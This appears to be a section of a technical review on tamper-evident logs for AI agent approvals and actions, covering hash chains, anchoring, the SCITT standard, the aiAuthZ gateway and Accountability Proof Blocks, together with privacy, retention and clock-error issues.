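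In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) used this principle to build a log for cases where nobody trusts the operator. They estimate that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, far more than a queue of approvals is likely to need.

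Crosby and Wallach's design also lets the operator prove that it has only added entries since an earlier root. In their example, an auditor has the roots from when the log held three events and when it held seven. The operator sends five hashes: one for events 1 and 2 together, one each for events 3 and 4, one for events 5 and 6 together, and one for event 7. The auditor treats events 4 to 7 as empty and recomputes the old root, then uses all five hashes to recompute the new one. If both match, the first three events are unchanged.

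The operator could still keep two versions of the log, one with the clerk's edit and one without, and show them to different people. Auditors therefore have to compare the roots they receive, or the operator has to publish each root where everyone can see it. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and require somebody to check every root, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks.

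### Anchoring the log elsewhere

*Anchoring* means saving the latest chain hash or root where the log's writers can't change it. It could be saved in locked cloud storage, a log run by another organization, or a public blockchain. Suppose the company anchors its log every evening. If somebody rebuilds the chain on Friday without the clerk's edit, the new chain won't produce the hash saved on Wednesday evening.

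Lines 5 and 6 have no such protection until Friday evening, so somebody could still rewrite the dispatch entry before then. The company can shorten this period by anchoring the log immediately after important events, such as an approval, an edit or a dispatch.

| What happens to an entry | Hash chain alone | Changing secret keys | Hash or root saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Detected unless the writer recalculates the later hashes | Detected if written before the takeover | Detected if written before the last save |
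| Removed from the middle | Detected unless the writer rebuilds the chain | Detected if written before the takeover | Detected if written before the last save |
| Cut from the end | Missed | Detected if the trusted machine expects a closing entry | Detected if written before the last save |
| Never written | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Cryptographic methods can't reveal a log entry that was never written, so if the clerk's edit left no entry, the company has to find the edit by comparing the queue with the approval. Each program can also number the entries it sends, so that a gap in the scheduler's numbers shows that an entry went missing in transit. Numbering doesn't help if the scheduler never recorded the event.

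### The SCITT standard

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the current standard for logs of signed statements. The IETF published the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Unlike Schrock's individual draft, it is a Proposed Standard with the IETF's approval.

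For the supplier transfer, the company's approval service would sign a statement containing the approval and send it to a *transparency service*, which runs the log. The transparency service verifies the signature, applies its registration rules, adds the statement and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the transparency service's public key can check offline that the log contains the statement.

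Each statement also names a subject, and if the company uses the action identifier as the subject, an auditor can collect every statement about one transfer. Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can change, delete or reorder entries, that everyone sees the same sequence, and that auditors can repeat the registration checks. The operator also has to log its registration rules, so it can't secretly relax them.

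The executor could refuse to send the transfer until it has the receipt for the approval. The transparency service may issue receipts some time after registration, which would delay an action meant to run immediately but hardly matters with a three-day wait. A statement can also go to several transparency services, each of which issues its own receipt.

SCITT doesn't establish that a statement is true, so if the approval service signs a false approval, the log preserves it along with evidence of who signed it. The standard's examples concern software supply chains, although Birkholz and colleagues say it applies to other kinds of statement. Schrock suggests registering his approval receipts in a SCITT log. The standard describes an architecture and includes no measurements of how well such logs work for agents.

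### Agent logs built and tested in 2026

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working gateway that decides whether an agent may call a tool. The gateway runs on a computer for which the agent has no credentials, and it adds every login result and every decision to a hash chain. Its verification program finds the first break in the chain and reports whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or an altered entry. The gateway can also supply the latest hash, which the operator has to save elsewhere to anchor the log. Kodathala acknowledges that without this saved copy, someone with full control of the database could rewrite the log undetected.

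By default, the gateway only returns its decision, and the agent's software makes the call. A log entry allowing the supplier transfer therefore shows that the agent requested it, but not that the bank received it. The company would still need entries for dispatch and receipt. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself, so it could record their dispatch.

All 58 of the gateway's software tests passed, including tests with edited and deleted log entries. The larger experiments measured whether the gateway blocked unauthorized calls and didn't test whether tampering could be detected from the log. Kodathala reports that each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, including two encrypted database writes. That seems too fast to include the writes, so the figure may cover only the policy check.

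The gateway also issues a QR code as a receipt for each message it accepts from a user. Kodathala tested 25 receipts in each of eight conditions, such as compression, cropping and screenshots. On average 94 percent verified, though 2 of the 25 failed even with unaltered images. The code covers the user's message rather than the tool call that follows, so it wouldn't prove which payload the finance manager approved. It also uses a keyed hash instead of a signature, so it wouldn't convince an outsider who distrusts the gateway.

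#### The Accountability Proof Block

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) presents the Accountability Proof Block, a signed record for restarting an agent that has halted. The software supplies the cause of the halt, the time, an event identifier, and hashes of the agent's history and original settings. A person adds a decision, its scope and a reason, then signs the whole record so that any later change to it can be detected.

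Fernandez didn't design this record for queued actions. Its scope field is free text, so the record would bind a transfer only if the company put the payload digest there. A company could still use the same structure to record a re-confirmation, with the detected difference as the evidence.

The tests covered both single records and the log that holds them:

- **Changed or forged records:** The verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts, 200 for each of nine methods.
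- **Changed logs:** It detected all 500 changes to ten-entry logs. The five methods were altering an entry, removing one from the middle, swapping two, forging a keyed hash, and forging one while repairing the link after it.
- **Repeated records:** The verifier accepted the same record 1,000 times when it checked only the time, and just once when it also kept a list of used identifiers.
- **Simultaneous writes:** Sixteen processes running in parallel wrote 800 records, and the log contained each exactly once.

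The code worked in the cases tested, but the tests didn't include removing entries from the end of the log. Doing so leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, although Fernandez says that any deletion breaks the chain. The company would have to save the latest hash elsewhere to detect this. The log also uses one fixed secret key, so anyone who obtained it could rebuild the chain, though they couldn't forge the signatures inside the records.

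#### Blockchain anchoring as a proposal

Brömme's paper proposes a design but reports no tests. The system captures each selected event, puts it in canonical form, hashes it, anchors the hash on a blockchain, issues a certificate, and later verifies the stored copy. Routine messages can share one Merkle root, while approvals and calls to outside tools may need immediate or individual anchoring.

Anchoring a record to a blockchain doesn't show whether the system captured the right event. An intruder who controls the logging program can suppress the real record and anchor a harmless-looking substitute. Brömme therefore suggests signing records at their source and separating the people who run the agents from those who control the anchoring. He also suggests logging the result of each verification. For the supplier transfer, this would show whether Wednesday night's reconciliation ran and what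 the result was.

Brömme accepts that a trusted timestamping service or a transparency log could replace the blockchain. For a company with one bank and one outside auditor, sending the auditor a hash every evening may give enough protection at much lower cost.

### Privacy and retention

Approval logs contain names, account numbers and sometimes whole emails. Brömme recommends keeping this content inside the company and anchoring only hashes, and SCITT also allows statements that contain a hash instead of the full payload. But a hash doesn't always conceal its input. Somebody who knows every field of a transfer except the amount can hash the transfer with each possible amount and see which result matches. There are only 10 million possible amounts in cents up to 100,000 euros, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Adding a long random value to the payload before hashing prevents this,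 as long as the company keeps that value secret. Schrock's format allows such salted hashes for sensitive fields.

aiAuthZ can delete a payload without breaking the hash chain that protects the log against alteration, because the chain covers only the payload's digest and the decision. The encrypted payload is stored separately. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the payload, keeps the entry and adds another recording the erasure.

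Kodathala says that the payload then can't be recovered. That may be too strong, because an old database backup could still contain it and the gateway still has the master key. If the content was predictable, someone could also confirm a guess by checking it against the remaining digest. To prevent both, the company would have to clear its backups and delete the random value together with the payload.

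Crosby and Wallach offer another method, in which the operator labels entries with attributes and deletes those covered by an agreed rule. The operator can then prove that it deleted no others. This would suit a company that wants to remove routine proposals after a month but keep approvals for years.

For a deferred action, the retention period should start when the action runs or someone cancels it. If the company deletes payloads 30 days after approval and a payment is scheduled for day 60, the approved version will be gone before the executor runs. The digest would still reveal a change, but not what had changed.

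Legal duties can require longer retention. Brömme notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, and sets retention periods in some cases. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires the organizations it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. A reliable log would help a company show when it discovered an altered payment and what it knew at each stage, though it wouldn't determine whether the company had to report the incident.

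### Clock errors

The phone, scheduler, executor and bank each have their own clock. If each clock can be off by up to *ε*, two timestamps show which event came first only if they differ by more than 2*ε*. If the clocks can be off by up to 30 seconds, the approval at 10:15 and the queue entry at 10:16 could have happened in either order, and reconciliation might wrongly report that the transfer entered the queue before the manager approved it.

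Clock errors can also cause the verifier to reject valid approvals. In Fernandez's tests, it accepted records timestamped up to 300 seconds in the past or future. Records with a clock error of 299 seconds always passed, and those with an error of 301 seconds always failed. The verifier would therefore reject every record from an approval phone whose clock was slightly more than five minutes wrong, even if nobody had tampered with the records.

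Hashes can show the order of log entries without accurate clocks. If the queue entry contains the hash of the approval entry, the scheduler must have written the queue entry after the approval entry existed. Each edit can also include the hash of the version it replaced. Brömme suggests adding sequence numbers, because the order of entries on a blockchain can depend on fees and network delays. An anchor shows that an entry existed by a certain time, but not when the event it records happened.

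The log should store both when each event happened and when its entry arrived. If the network fails on Wednesday afternoon and the accounting system doesn't send line 4 until Friday, the two times show why the edit is missing from Wednesday night's log. The comparison with the queue would have revealed the changed payload anyway.
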